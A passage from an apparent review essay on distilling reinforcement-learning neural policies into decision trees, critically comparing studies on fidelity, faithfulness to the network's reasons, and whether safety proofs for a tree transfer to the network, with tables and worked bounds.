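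The largest of Bewley's driving trees show the opposite failure. They crashed about twice as often as medium-sized trees despite more than 99.9% agreement. At 99.9% agreement, 63% of runs with 1,000 decisions would contain at least one disagreement if errors were independent. The more likely explanation for the crashes is covariate shift, in which a tree's mistakes lead it to states that the original policy rarely visits. A test on the original policies' states can't reveal this. The medium-sized trees presumably recovered better from their own mistakes.

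Bewley also cites the soft trees that Coppens and colleagues trained to imitate a network in a Mario game. The trees' reward levelled off about 30% below the network's and did not improve when the depth increased from 6 to 7, which doubles the size of the tree. He takes this as a sign that fidelity and return differ, but that follows only if the larger tree was more faithful to the network, and he gives no fidelity figures to show that it was.

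Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested how pruning affects the two measures. Their trees have linear formulas in the leaves and predict the network's Q-value for each action. Fidelity here is the median absolute error of these predictions, so lower is better. For each of three tasks, they trained two networks with similar returns, one of which tolerated more noise in its Q-values before it played worse. After distillation, they pruned branches that predicted Q-values on new data less accurately than the node above them.

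| Task and network | Q-value error, before and after pruning | Return, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, less tolerant | 3.30 → 1.20 | 19 → 17 |
| Cart-pole, more tolerant | 1.60 → 1.42 | 54 → 62 |
| Acrobot, less tolerant | 25.6 → 25.9 | −306 → −330 |
| Acrobot, more tolerant | 21.2 → 20.7 | −352 → −247 |
| Mountain car, less tolerant | 140 → 131 | −200 → −200 |
| Mountain car, more tolerant | 497 → 480 | −155 → −156 |

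For the less tolerant cart-pole network, pruning cut the error by almost two thirds, but the tree still kept the pole up for less time than random pushes do (about 21 steps). In acrobot, the error hardly changed, but the return improved considerably for one network and fell for the other. In mountain car, the trees with the smaller error never reached the hilltop, while those with more than three times that error came close to their network's return of −141.

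A policy depends only on which Q-value is highest, so a tree with small errors in its Q-values can choose a different action from the network while a tree with larger errors chooses the same one. Suppose the network's values are −50 for left and −51 for right, so it goes left. A tree that predicts −60 and −61 is off by 10 on both and still goes left, while one that predicts −50.6 and −50.4 is off by only 0.6 on both but goes right.

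Another weakness of the mountain-car comparison is that the trees imitate two different networks, whose Q-values may have different scales. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a loss of one point per step, true values in this task lie between −100 and 0. Two sets of predictions that differ by several hundred can't both be estimates of the return, so the error is hard to interpret. None of the cart-pole trees were good controllers either. The best kept the pole up for 75 of 500 steps.

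Green and Sheppard also found that, in cart-pole and mountain car, trees distilled from the more tolerant network always played better than trees distilled from the less tolerant one, although the two networks played about equally well. They suggest that a tree's errors take it into states where the less tolerant network has no reliable policy to copy.

### Making fidelity a target

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER aims at return and doesn't reward similarity to the network. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for dissimilarity from the return:

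$$R(s)=U(s)-\eta\,\big(\pi_N(a\mid s)-\pi_S(a\mid s)\big)^2.$$

U is the discounted return, the bracket is the difference between the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to the action, and η sets the weight given to fidelity. In each round, a mixture of the network and the surrogate plays the game, and the algorithm fits a new surrogate to the enlarged data. It keeps the new surrogate only if its penalised return is higher than the old one's. It also keeps a ranked collection of at most ten surrogates and discards the weakest after small tests.

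Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Besides trees, they used a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the network's action in the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which separates actions by boundaries in the state space. They averaged the results over ten training runs and measured agreement on the states the network itself visited.

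| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Win rate, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Win rate, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbour | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

With three marines, FIPE's tree was far more faithful than the other trees and won more often. With eight, all five surrogates agreed with the network about equally often, but their win rates ranged from under 1% to almost 79%. The most faithful surrogate, FIPE's tree, won less than a quarter of its battles. The support vector machine agreed with the network only slightly more often than VIPER's tree did, but won over a hundred times as often. Its disagreements were presumably in less important states,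 though average agreement doesn't show where they occurred. The models that won most are also much harder to read than a tree, especially with this many inputs.

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't reduce return because it vanishes as the surrogate converges to the network, but a small tree can't converge that far. Their comparison also doesn't show whether the gain in fidelity came from the penalty or the ranked collection.

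*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) lets the user set a fidelity target in advance. Each node in its trees is an action rather than a test of a state variable, and each path from the root is a sequence of actions that the network may take from the current state. To build a tree, the algorithm simulates many copies of the situation, typically 1,000 or 2,000. After each step, it groups the copies by the action the network would choose next. It starts with only the most common action and assigns every copy to it, then adds further actions until the total loss, according to the network's Q-values, falls below a threshold δ*. It also stops at the maximum number of branches, even if the loss is still above the threshold, so the target isn't guaranteed.

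In a task where an agent decides which cities start vaccinating first, using these trees lowered the average score by 1.6%, from −149.8 to −152.2. Using LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, lowered it by 23.0%. One tree showed that the network prioritizes cities with many susceptible people over those with the most infections.

These scores are weak evidence of fidelity. When such a tree is in control, the network still picks the best action among those the tree allows, and in the grid-world experiments the network took over completely at the end of each branch. Loosening the target from 0.005 to 0.1 in those experiments produced shallower trees and reduced the loss of return from 5.7% to 3.1%. Mern and colleagues attribute such improvements to the earlier return to the original policy, so a better score can mean that the tree described less of the policy's behaviour.

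Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, extend the target beyond actions. Every leaf of their tree predicts the agent's action, the value of the state, and how the state will change in the next step. The algorithm chooses each split by a weighted sum,

$$Q^*=\theta_A\frac{Q_A}{I_A}+\theta_V\frac{Q_V}{I_V}+\theta_D\frac{Q_D}{I_D},$$

where each Q is the reduction in the variation of actions, values or state changes, each I is the variation before any split, and the weights θ are up to the user. The tree also records how often the agent moves from one leaf to another, so a reader can follow its likely path.

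Bewley and Lawry tested this on a vehicle that accelerates left or right along a straight road, with four different reward functions and up to 200 leaves. Each kind of prediction was most accurate when the tree was grown for it alone. With equal weights, large trees predicted actions and state changes almost as well as the specialised trees, but values noticeably less well. In some regions the value varied a lot while the action stayed the same, so a split that helped predict one didn't help predict the other. Separating such regions doesn't improve a tree that only imitates actions, so a reader can't learn from that tree where the value is low. The vehicle has only two state variables, and predicting all three quantities with one tree could reduce accuracy more in larger tasks.

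### What a fidelity figure needs beside it

An agreement percentage is of little use unless readers know the distribution of states it was measured on. Dahlin and colleagues' 80% was measured on a grid and FIPE's 79% on the network's own states, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Reports should also give the share of states in which the network chooses its most common action, since a rule that always chose that action would match the network that often. For critical states, readers need to know how the states were selected, how many were tested and how often the surrogate agreed with the network on them. With 50 independently sampled critical states and 90% agreement, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

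High agreement is more impressive from a small surrogate, because a large enough tree can reproduce almost any set of records. MoËT's 99% agreement in cart-pole is impressive partly because its mixture amounts to a single linear inequality, while VIPER used a tree of depth 6 to reach 97%.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Vasic and colleagues trained at least five VIPER trees for every depth and compared the best, which shows what a method can achieve but overstates what one run will deliver. Researchers who want to explain one particular network should keep it fixed and repeat only the distillation, but those who claim that a method produces faithful surrogates in general have to train new networks as well.

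A usable report could read as follows, with invented figures: "The tree has 31 nodes. Over ten distillations of the same network, it agreed with the network in 96–98% of the states the network visits and 91–95% of the states the tree visits. The most common action accounts for 55% of choices in the network's states. In 400 states where the worst action loses at least half the remaining return, the tree agreed with the network in 70–88%." A reader could see that this tree is least reliable in the states where mistakes lose the most return.

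## Whether the surrogate shows the network's own reasons

A surrogate can choose the same actions as its network for different reasons. The network's reasons here are the inputs its choice depends on and how the choice depends on them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows these reasons correctly, so a tree can have perfect fidelity without being faithful.

### Two inputs that always move together

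Suppose a warehouse robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle with both a laser and a camera, and the two readings are always identical in the training simulation. The network brakes if the laser reading is below 2 metres and does not use the camera. CART then fits a tree to the network's recorded actions. Splitting on the camera reading separates those actions exactly as well as splitting on the laser reading, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The tree may therefore brake if the camera reading is below 2 metres.

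| Situation | Laser | Camera | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, obstacle near | 1 m | 1 m | brakes | brakes |
| Simulation, path clear | 10 m | 10 m | drives on | drives on |
| Obstacle near, camera faulty | 1 m | 10 m | brakes | drives on |
| Obstacle near, laser faulty | 10 m | 1 m | drives on | brakes |

Fidelity is 100% in the simulation and 0% in the two cases with a faulty sensor. Recording more simulated runs would not reveal the difference, and neither would DAgger, because the readings stay identical whichever policy drives. An engineer who trusts the tree might conclude that the robot doesn't need its laser, even though a faulty laser would make the network drive the robot into an obstacle.

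Inputs can also be correlated because of how the network behaves. If the network always slows down near obstacles, its records contain no fast approaches, and a tree trained on them may test speed when the network is actually responding to distance. Collecting data while the tree drives does help in that case, because the tree's mistakes produce new combinations of speed and distance.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can use entirely different features from the model it explains, when the features it uses carry enough information to reconstruct the ones it omits. They also wrote rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated a deliberately misleading explanation that left both out and favoured features that experts would expect, such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8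 times more likely to trust the rules after seeing this explanation than after seeing the rules themselves. In the robot example, CART could produce a misleading explanation by accident.

### The missing premise

Someone who reads a tree to understand a network relies on an inference like this:

1. The tree and the network choose the same action in the recorded states.
2. The tree's action in a state depends on the inputs it tests on the way to the leaf.
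3. Therefore the network's action depends on those inputs.

In the robot example, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The inference needs a further premise about interventions, which are deliberate changes to one input while the others stay fixed. Write $s_{i\to v}$ for the state s with input i set to the value v. The premise is that

$$S(s_{i\to v}) = N(s_{i\to v})$$

for all the states, inputs and values that matter to the user. In other words, the surrogate S and the network N must also agree on altered states, including those that never came up in training. The robot's tree fails this as soon as anyone changes one reading without the other.

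Which changes matter depends on what the explanation is for. A faulty sensor is a realistic change and worth testing. Other changes produce physically impossible states, which the network was not trained on and where its action may be arbitrary. If the premise held for every change, realistic or not, the tree would be exactly equivalent to the network.

### A test on Atari games

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Atari Domain through a Surrogate Model*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tested something close to this premise on 13 games. They trained Rainbow agents, an improved kind of deep Q-network, on screen images for a million steps per game. The trees received a list of sprites, the separate objects on the screen. A program produced this list by treating the most common colour as background, grouping adjacent pixels of the same colour, and recording each group's position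 and velocity.

For each game, they recorded 25 runs, each starting with 0 to 24 idle steps, and fitted a tree to them using a software library's default settings. On held-out parts of these runs, the trees' accuracy in predicting the network's actions ranged from 74.1% (Boxing) to 98.7% (Kung Fu Master). In a harder version, where the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 91.8%. On five further runs with longer idle starts and no random repeats, accuracy ranged from 58.0% to 99.9%.

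Sieusahai and Guzdial also altered the states, because a tree might predict the right action for the wrong reason. For this test they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees, which gave them more splits to search. In each state they calculated how much every sprite contributed to the ensemble's prediction and selected the top 10%. They gave these sprites the values they had in other recorded states, producing up to 800 altered versions of the state. They kept the version that most weakened the ensemble's original prediction, without consulting the network. If the network relied on the same sprites, its action should change as well.

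It did so in 72% of cases on average. These are the results for five of the games:

| Game | Single tree's accuracy on new runs | Network changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 86.0% |
| Gopher | 98.1% | 46.8% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 40.6% |

The results for Gopher and Asterix show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score on this test. The average of 72% is evidence against the worst case, illustrated by the robot example, where changing the camera reading would never change the network's action. Sieusahai and Guzdial draw a stronger conclusion, that the surrogate and the network make decisions in strongly aligned ways. To support it, they would need a control in which they altered other sprites to a similar extent, and they report none. The network might change its action after almost any disturbance of that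 size. The Boxing result gives some reason to suspect this, because the tree predicted the network poorly there, yet the network's action changed in 86% of cases.

The test is also lenient, because any change of action counts as a success, even if the new action isn't the one the ensemble predicted. It doesn't check whether the network relies on sprites that the ensemble neglects. Sieusahai and Guzdial expect a single tree to give similar results because it was about as accurate as the ensemble, but the robot example shows that two equally accurate models can depend on different inputs.

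### Too many trees, foreign features and long paths

Different trees can fit the same network equally well. If the robot's tree tested distance five times, each test could use either sensor, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible trees. All of them would choose the same actions in every recorded state, but each would imply different reasons for the network's choices. Researchers can distill several trees and check whether they test the same inputs. Trees that differ can't all be right about the network's reasons, but trees that agree may all be wrong in the same way, for instance because the fitting algorithm always takes the first of two equally good inputs. Only interventions on the network can show which tree is right.

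Another difficulty arises when the tree's features are not the network's inputs. Sieusahai and Guzdial's networks received pixels, and so did the Pong network that Bastani and colleagues distilled into a tree with seven hand-made inputs. A tree that tests the ball's velocity may describe the network's behaviour well even if the network computes nothing that corresponds to velocity. Converting pixels into objects can also create objects that are not in the game. In Breakout, the ball and the paddle have the same colour, so the conversion program merged them into a new sprite whenever they touched, and the tree used that sprite. To find out whether the network responds to such a feature, researchers have to change it on the screen and run the network again.

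Qian and colleagues reduce the mismatch by giving their surrogates 16 numbers that a learned image encoder extracts from the screen. These inputs are closer to what the network computes, but they are unlabelled, which makes the explanation harder to understand. In the earlier version of this work, Qian and Zhao report that feature 12 contributed most to the output of one Ms. Pac-Man network, and features 13 and 14 to that of another. Readers cannot tell from this whether these features represent ghosts, pellets or something else.

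Large trees are hard to follow even when every feature has a clear meaning. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests per decision, but the whole tree is too large for anyone to grasp, and unbalanced trees can have much longer paths. In a search-and-rescue task from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the example path for a single move lists 32 conditions, 13 of which only rule out rooms where the engineer could be. The tree needs many tests to narrow down a position that one number could give.

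Small trees sometimes agree with the network as often as large ones. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes trees with only as many leaves as there are actions. In six tasks, this limit never reduced accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, and in a StarCraft II task the small tree was more accurate than the unlimited one (97.4% compared with 86.0%). However, the small tree for a simulated two-legged walker predicted only 68.0% of the network's actions, and the unlimited tree did little better.

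### What outcome the agent was aiming for

People often explain an action by its purpose, such as going to a room to rescue someone. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) define an agent's intended outcome as the future states that went into its estimate of an action's value. They argue that it is impossible in general to recover these outcomes from an agent after training.

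Their proof uses a small example. An agent at the start can go up or down, and either way its best next move earns a reward of 2, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take. They conclude that interpreting an agent after training is impossible whenever a task has several optimal policies.

The example supports a narrower claim, that Q-values alone don't show what the agent's training led it to expect. Someone with all the Q-values, the rules of the environment and the agent's way of breaking ties could follow the policy and see which route it takes, but the outcome may differ from what the agent learned to expect. A Q-value of 10 can stand for a certain reward of 10 or for an even chance of 0 or 20. The difference matters when the training data were unrepresentative. Yau and colleagues trained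 a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. A simulation of the real game would use the true odds, so it wouldn't reveal this mistake.

Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. For each state s and action a, a belief map H(s,a) holds the expected number of future visits to every pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The algorithm updates the map alongside the Q-values, from the same experience. Multiplying the expected visits by the rewards R then gives the Q-value:

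$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\;R(s',a') = Q(s,a).$$

This equation holds exactly if the algorithm stores both quantities in tables that start at zero. Deep networks start from random values, so the equation is only approximate for them. Researchers also cannot add a belief map to a network after training.

The result concerns agents that learn values. It limits surrogates meant to show the network's goals, but not trees that only describe which inputs lead to which action. A tree that reproduces Q-values, like those of Green and Sheppard, can't show which outcomes the values stand for. Bewley and Lawry's TRIPLETREE records how the agent moved between leaves in its runs, but what happened there may differ from the outcomes its values stand for. Explanations in words are especially prone to this problem because they so often name a goal.

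### What people do with the explanations

*Distal Explanations* also reports a study of how such explanations help people. Each explanation had three parts: the tests on the surrogate tree's path, a diagram of cause and effect in the game, and a prediction of the later action that the current one makes possible. For example, an agent might train soldiers because it has too few and will need them to attack next. The method removes any test on a variable outside the diagram's chain of causes for that action. This shortens the explanations, but it could also hide a fault, because an irrelevant variable would be left out even if the network relied on it.

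Ninety participants watched agents in three StarCraft II scenarios, asked why the agents had or hadn't taken certain actions, and then answered questions about new situations. They predicted the agent's next action in two scenarios and chose their own action in the third, where they worked with the agent. The table gives the share of correct answers. The causal explanations came from an older method that uses the diagram without the tree.

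| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Explanation with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The study gives two different figures for the causal explanation in the first scenario. The explanations with the tree beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than the causal explanations only in the building task, where participants didn't have to predict the agent. Their clearest benefit was therefore helping people cooperate with the agent. Even correct predictions would not have shown that participants understood the agent's reasons, since a tree that gives the wrong reasons can also predict well.

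In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the researchers distilled a policy into a decision tree with DAgger, listed the conditions on the tree's path for the current state, and asked GPT-4 and other language models to explain the action from those conditions. They wrote the test agents' policies by hand so that they knew the true reasons. Some agents explored every room before helping anyone, some cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, and some followed a fixed route regardless of what they saw.

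An expert checked GPT-4's explanations in sets of 20. The next table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy when given the tree's path, examples of the agent's past actions, or neither. For the first two strategies, the table covers only states where both strategies would have led to the same move.

| Actual strategy | Tree's path | Past actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
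| Rescue at once | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that any agent in a rescue task is trying to rescue people. Giving it the path corrected this assumption, but its explanations still contained mistakes about specific goals. When an exploring agent was several steps from its destination, only 25% of the explanations based on the path named the right destination. Given past actions, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly in 65% of cases but identified the strategy in only 5%. The agent followed a fixed route, mostly north and south, so GPT-4 could predict its next move without understanding the strategy.

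In a study with 29 participants, explanations based on the path helped people predict the agent's next move better than explanations based on past actions, the bare list of conditions, or no explanation. Whether participants reported false information in an explanation had no significant relation to whether it contained any. They also showed no significant preference for the path-based explanations over those based on past actions. Some liked an explanation they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

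These experiments don't establish that the method works for neural networks. Hand-written rules are much closer in form to a tree than a network is, so a tree is more likely to recover their reasons. The trees agreed with the policies in 75% to 100% of cases, and the system gives explanations only where the two agree. This prevents it from explaining an action the agent didn't take, but the robot's tree would pass the same check throughout the simulation. The researchers concede that the explanations aren't guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, and argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. That may be enough for predicting an agent's next move, but an engineer deciding whether the robot needs its laser has to know which sensor the network uses.

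### Searching the policy itself

The engineer could find out by changing one reading at a time and running the network. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this systematically, without a surrogate. The algorithm starts from one state, changes a single variable by one unit, checks the policy's action, and continues outwards from every state where the action stays the same. All the states it can reach without the action changing form the robustness region. The smallest changes that lead to a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. Both come directly from the policy, so there is no gap in fidelity.

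They tried it on a taxi task with a 5 × 5 grid, where the state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. When the taxi stood beside the passenger, a trained network chose to pick the passenger up. The robustness region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, so the network's choice depended on both positions, as it should. In another state, where the network correctly drove south, the region covered 125 of the task's 500 states. A half-trained network drove north there, away from the passenger, and any change to the state altered its action.

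The exactness of Elashkin and Grumberg's method limits its scale. The method requires separate variables with discrete values, and they tested it only on the taxi task and a 6 × 6 grid world. The computation grows with the number of states in the region and along its edge. A shorter version stops once it has found the nearest states with a different action, but even that soon requires a lot of computation. If the nearest such state is ten steps away, the search covers up to 221 states with two numerical variables and up to about 1.26 million with eight. The result explains only one decision, whereas a faithful tree covers the whole policy.

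## Why a proof about the surrogate is not a proof about the network

A tree that covers the whole policy is also useful for safety proofs, because a solver can check every leaf. The resulting proof, called a certificate, shows that a policy in closed loop satisfies a stated property within a stated model of the environment. This is enough if the tree controls the system, but if the network does, the engineer has to infer the network's safety from the tree's. That inference, called transfer, requires more than high fidelity.

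### A corridor with a pit at the end

Set out by premises, the inference is this:

1. The surrogate never enters an unsafe state.
2. The surrogate and the network choose the same action in almost every state.
3. Therefore the network never, or almost never, enters an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor in 200 steps, and the last step is beside a pit. The tree and the network both go straight for the first 199 steps. At the last step, the tree turns away from the pit, but the network walks into it. The two policies agree in 199 of 200 states. A proof that the tree always avoids the pit would be correct, but even with 99.5% agreement, it would not show that the network is safe.

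The proof and the measurement in this example are both sound, but reading 0.5% as a small risk is a mistake. Fidelity is measured per step, while safety concerns the whole episode, which a single wrong step can make unsafe.

A tree could plausibly be safer than the network it imitates. A small tree has few leaves, so it may apply one rule to every pit, such as turning away, while the network has a flaw at one particular pit. Several of the distilled trees described earlier outperformed their networks. VIPER's weights would not necessarily prevent this mismatch, since the network's own Q-values probably understate the danger of that pit.

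### How much fidelity can guarantee

Fidelity gives an upper bound on the network's risk. Let p(N) be the probability that the network fails during an episode of H steps, p(S) the same probability for the surrogate, and ε the share of steps on which the two disagree.

Start both policies from the same state and expose them to the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. In an episode without any disagreement, the network therefore fails only if the surrogate does. Any additional failures of the network must come from episodes with at least one disagreement:

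$$p(N) \le p(S) + \Pr[\text{at least one disagreement}].$$

The last probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of disagreeing at step 1, at step 2 and so on up to step H. This sum is the expected number of disagreements per episode, H·ε, so

$$p(N) \le p(S) + H\varepsilon.$$

The formula resembles DAgger's bound uTε, with u equal to 1 because an episode can fail only once. It limits how much worse the network can be than the surrogate, while DAgger's bound limits the reverse.

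The first disagreement always happens in a state that both policies reach, so the bound holds whether the disagreement rate ε is measured on the states the network visits or on those the surrogate visits. It doesn't hold if ε is measured on an even grid or at random points. The training set that DAgger and VIPER accumulate is also unsuitable, because many of its states come from running earlier trees. A disagreement that occurs in every real episode may make up a tiny part of such a set. The starting states and environment used to measure ε must also be those that the certificate covers.

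In the corridor, the network's failure probability equals the bound. Both policies visit the same 200 states and disagree at one, so ε is 1/200 under either distribution and H·ε is 1. The surrogate never fails, so the bound is 0 + 1 = 1, and the network always fails. The bound is also exact for smaller risks. If the network has its flaw at the pit in only a tenth of all corridors, agreement rises to 99.95%, H·ε falls to 0.1, and the network fails in 10% of episodes. Fidelity and episode length alone therefore cannot give a better general bound.

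As the first inequality shows, a better bound requires the share of episodes with at least one disagreement. At 98% agreement over 200 steps, H·ε is 4, which is useless as a limit on a probability. But if all the disagreements fall in 2% of the episodes, the network's failure probability exceeds the surrogate's by at most 2 percentage points. If researchers estimate either the agreement rate or the share of episodes from a sample, the resulting guarantee for the network is only statistical, even if they have a strict proof for the tree.

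### What VIPER's certificates cover

The VIPER paper contains several verification experiments, and readers can easily attribute their results to the wrong policy. One measures robustness. A policy is robust at a state, up to a given distance, if no change to the state's numbers within that distance alters the action. For a tree, a program can check every leaf that gives a different action and calculate how far the state would have to shift to reach it. Bastani and colleagues did this for their 769-node Pong tree at five random states, in just under 2.9 seconds per state.

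For comparison, Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, a solver made for neural networks, to check a network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. It also found the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The network that the tree imitates plays from screen images, so they trained a separate network on the tree's seven inputs for this test. The experiment therefore compares the speed of two kinds of check, but doesn't show how robust the original network is. A small shift in the ball's position isn't a small change in the original network's inputs, because it moves a whole group of pixels.

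In the simplified game of Pong used by Bastani and colleagues, a safety proof can hold for play of any length. A ball that starts in the upper half of the screen must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it, so a solver that rules out a miss during those steps rules it out forever. The 31-node tree fails when the ball starts at a certain position near the edge of the screen. The network did not fail from that position, but the researchers say they have no way of knowing whether it fails from others.

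The solver could prove that the tree never loses after either of two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problematic region, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. The first proof covers an edited tree and the second covers a different game, so neither proof shows whether the network ever loses the original game.

The clearest example is the cart-pole experiment on stability. A controller is stable if the system approaches its target from every nearby state. In cart-pole, the target is for the pole to be upright and the system at rest. Bastani and colleagues state that neither their tree nor their network was stable, although the tree earned the full return of 200. So they distilled a new tree from an iterative linear quadratic regulator, which calculates its actions from a model of the physics. This tree has three nodes, with a linear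 formula in each leaf.

The proof that the tree is stable uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the target and decreases along every nearby path. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and covers all states within 0.03 of the target in each of the four numbers that describe the state, under a polynomial approximation of the physics. This tree was made without a neural network, and applying its certificate to the cart-pole network would lead to a conclusion that the same paper contradicts.

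Bewley reads these experiments as attempts to prove properties of "the black box itself", and calls them debatable if the tree's training states don't represent those the network encounters. This reading is unfair to the paper, which claims only to prove properties of the extracted trees and offers them as policies to use. His warning is correct for anyone who does try to transfer a proof from the tree to the network, but it is too mild, because in the corridor the transfer fails even though both encounter exactly the same states.

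### Drones on a grid

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, draw conclusions about the network from the tree. They trained teams of three to seven simulated drones to find three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Each run lasts up to 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one square, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within range. The main results are for five drones.

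For each drone's network, CART fits one tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. With the 14 raw observations as inputs, the trees agreed with the networks in 78.2% of held-out cases. With 50 hand-made features, such as the distance to the nearest target or the number of drones within range, agreement rose to 97.9%. These trees have about 1,800 tests each.

Farooq and Iqbal then translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random transitions. Unlike the trees, the model carries out each leaf's action with a probability that averages 0.94 and otherwise picks another action at random, which is meant to represent the leaf's errors. Because a model of the whole team would be too large, PRISM checks collisions for two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. The sum of the results for all pairs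 is an upper limit on the probability of any collision, provided that the figures for the pairs are right.

Farooq and Iqbal used PRISM to check 18 properties. By their count 16 held, including all five safety properties. They then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the six properties for which they report both PRISM and simulation results, with 95% confidence margins.

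| Property | Requirement | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| The drones keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| They capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
| They capture all targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |
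| They coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |

For the safety properties in the table, model and simulation differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. For liveness properties, which require that something desirable eventually happens, the gap reaches 4.4 points. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the trees and networks disagree. Of the disagreements, 68% occur when at least three other drones are within range, and only 7% when another drone is close enough that a collision is near. They don't report how common these close encounters are, so the trees may be no more accurate there than elsewhere.

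Farooq and Iqbal also write that the safety gaps all lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but in every row the model's figure lies outside the interval around the networks' figure. The margins match what one would calculate for a sample of 10,000 episodes, so the differences are probably real, though small. The networks do better in all six rows, partly because the model includes random actions. When Farooq and Iqbal removed those actions, the collision figure fell from 0.3% to 0.25%. The table omits two of the five safety properties, the absence of deadlock and an unbroken chain of communication, so there is no evidence that those transfer.

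The count of 16 is also doubtful, because two of the results behind it conflict. One property requires the drones to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%, and another requires them to capture all targets within 200 steps with a probability of 50%. With three targets and episodes of 200 steps, both properties describe the same event, yet the paper counts the first as satisfied and reports a probability of 43.8% for the second.

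### What the bound says about the drones

Farooq and Iqbal state the bound from above as a proposition and report what it gives for their system. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021,

$$H\varepsilon = 200\times 0.021 = 4.2.$$

A limit of 4.2 on a probability says nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. They acknowledge this and rely on the simulation instead.

The same formula shows what fidelity they would need. The model's collision probability is 0.3% and the requirement is 1%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements:

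$$\varepsilon \le \frac{0.01-0.003}{200} = 0.000035.$$

Fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965%, or at most one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. The measured rate of disagreement is 600 times higher. Larger trees would hardly help, because more than doubling the number of tests, to about 4,200, raised fidelity only to 98.3%. Demonstrating the required fidelity with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent decisions without any disagreement, and the validation set contains only 20,000.

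This calculation is still too generous, because it treats the team as a single policy. Five drones make five decisions at every step, and a disagreement in any of them can change the whole team's trajectory. In the worst case, the expected number of disagreements per episode is 5 × 4.2 = 21, and each drone's tree would need a fidelity of 99.9993%. Even counting only the 7% of disagreements that occur close to another drone, each drone would have 0.29 per episode, far above the 0.007 allowed, and a disagreement further away can also lead to a collision later.

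A second worst-case calculation in the paper concerns the statistics that stand in for the other drones. For seven drones there are 21 pairs. Farooq and Iqbal assume an error of at most 0.08 percentage points per pair, add up the errors to

$$21\times 0.08 = 1.68 \text{ percentage points},$$

and conclude that the total stays well below the threshold of 1%. It doesn't, because 1.68 is already more than 1. Together with the calculated collision probability of 0.41%, the worst case is 2.09%. Even for five drones, with ten pairs, it is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1%.

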